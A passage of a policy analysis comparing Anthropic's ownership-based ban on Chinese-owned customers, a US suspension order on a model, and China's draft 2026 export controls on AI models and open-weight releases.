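The argument about China is therefore much stronger against an order like the one in June than against a narrow safeguard. The order blocked every use of Fable 5, including work on spreadsheets and essays that customers could easily do with another model. Few of those customers would leave over a narrow safeguard, such as a model refusing to write exploits.

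### The customers Anthropic refuses

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling Claude to companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in China or other places where it doesn't offer its services. The ban applies even if the customer operates elsewhere. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and Dario Amodei later spoke of several hundred million.

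Both figures come from Anthropic, which often presents the ban as a sacrifice. Even $200 million would have been about 4% of its 2025 revenue and probably more than it lost in the June suspension. But without the ban, Anthropic still could not have sold Claude to everyone in China. The Straits Times notes that China's AI industry works under strict content controls and a licensing regime.

Anthropic justified the ban by the risk that Chinese-controlled companies might have to share data or help the country's military and intelligence services. Principle, law and commercial interest can all support refusing a customer for that reason, but not equally in every case. Consider three possible customers:

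- A Chinese military contractor. Export law may already forbid the sale, and Anthropic's stated principles oppose it. The ban costs almost nothing.
- The research laboratory of a Chinese AI company. It might use Claude's answers to train a competing model, so refusing it protects Anthropic's business as well as security.
- A Chinese-owned clothing shop in Singapore that wants help with its website. The sale would normally be legal and profitable, and the shop is no threat to Anthropic as a competitor.

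The ban covers all three. Commercial interest can explain the second refusal, but it hardly explains the third, unless Anthropic values its reputation in Washington more than the shop's money. The ban is therefore better evidence that Anthropic acted on principle than a ban on AI laboratories alone would have been.

Concern about copying has also become government policy. In September 2026 a joint US statement accused Alibaba and DeepSeek of using distillation since at least 2024 to draw information from American models "at an industrial scale", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Distillation is a safety problem because it could spread a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But American developers and officials also have an interest in attributing Chinese progress to copying, and the accusation doesn't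 establish how much of that progress came from distillation.

A ban based on ownership is a crude defence against distillation. A Chinese laboratory can still buy access through a company that isn't Chinese-owned, while a Chinese-owned clothing shop loses access for no benefit.

### China's Announcement 48

China also faces a conflict between selling models and controlling them. On October 16, 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), 23 of them concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that the draft would ban exports of six of these and require licences for the other 17.

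The ministry's stated aim is to keep AI under human control and stop hostile groups from using it against infrastructure, defence and government systems (Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, a second aim is to protect China's intellectual property. Beijing has used the catalogue in commercial disputes before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

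On hacking, the draft separates attack from defence much as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1. It would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and disguises it from security software, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack sensitive systems. Technology that helps people find vulnerabilities would need a licence.

For large models, the draft would require a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

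- Its developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it. As of October 20 no released Chinese model was thought to have reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth as many, according to ChinaTalk.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.
- It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export on a measure such as performance, safety or amount of use.

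The last test could cover small, cheap models because they are popular. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter's ranking in October even though DeepSeek had no model above two trillion parameters. The model's weights are already public, so the draft would not apply to it, but an equally popular successor might need a licence. The test also depends on the date, so a developer could in principle avoid it by waiting a few months until newer models had overtaken its own, provided the model met neither of the other two tests.

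Licences would become compulsory only when the revised catalogue takes effect, but since October 16 exporters have had to register any listed technology before sending it abroad, even if they had already started the export. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes registration as a filing, not an approval. Registration is required when a Chinese company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with an interim system like this and thinks the government wants better information before it decides what to license.

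### When does a Chinese model leave China?

MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside it, according to the ministry's answers in Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Its treatment of hosted models is almost the opposite of the Commerce Department's in June:

| What the developer does | China's draft, for a restricted model | The US order of June 12 |
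|---|---|---|
| Lets a customer in Paris use the model on a server at home | No export licence needed | Licence needed |
| Installs the model on its own servers in Frankfurt | Licence needed, but it may be automatic | Licence needed |
| Gives the weights to a customer in Paris | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence needed, but it should be automatic | Did not arise |

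The Chinese approach is easier to apply, because a developer knows where its files are but often doesn't know who its users are. It also matches the older US guidance that using software in the cloud is not an export. But it would not stop a hacker abroad from getting dangerous help from a hosted model, which is what worried American officials.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. The draft doesn't cover technology that is already public, but National Law Review explains that a first release doesn't qualify, because the weights are secret until the developer publishes them. The ministry says open-source releases will get automatic licences, so they can go ahead almost as soon as the developer files, but it hasn't yet defined the procedure or said who is eligible. Approval would also be the government's last chance to intervene before the weights become public.

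The interim registration rules are even less clear about publishing model weights. A free licence that lets anyone download a model might count as licensing technology for use abroad. But the registration form has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the export, and a developer that puts its weights on a public website knows none of these in advance. The form also has a field for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) concluded on November 20 that which activities companies must register remained unsettled.

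Where a developer publishes its weights might matter too. If Moonshot uploads weights to Hugging Face, an American website, it clearly sends them out of China. If it posts them on a Chinese website and a student in Delhi downloads them, Moonshot itself has sent nothing abroad, although the weights still leave China.

The comment period ended on November 15 without settling these questions. On December 1, the law firm Yulchon still expected the ministries to set the final scope (*China Moves To Expand Export Controls*, 2026). Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also described the changes as a proposal.

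### Control or reach

Chinese developers gave up revenue by publishing their weights, but ChinaTalk credits this openness with winning them trust, recognition and users around the world. The draft rule makes it less certain that they will keep publishing weights, just as some developers have more reason to charge for access. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft rule, fear of misuse and the prospect of higher revenue could each explain that decision, and nothing public shows which mattered most.

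Other developers may hurry to publish large models before the rule becomes final. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology gives them an incentive to do so. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, with about three trillion parameters, eight days after the draft appeared, though it could have planned that date long before. Later models will be harder to keep below the size limit, since Alibaba said in September that it wanted to develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

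If licences are slow to arrive, the simplest way to serve foreigners will be to keep the model in China and sell access to it. Customers would have to send their data there and would no longer have a copy that nobody else can switch off. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam expects uncertainty for Indian companies that use Chinese models. A bank in Mumbai could keep running its current Qwen model on its own servers, but it might not get the next version.

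The effect therefore depends on how the ministry handles automatic licences. If it approves open releases within a day, Chinese developers will keep most of their reach. If officials can delay a release without giving reasons, a company that left Anthropic because the US government might cut off its access will face a similar risk from the Chinese government.
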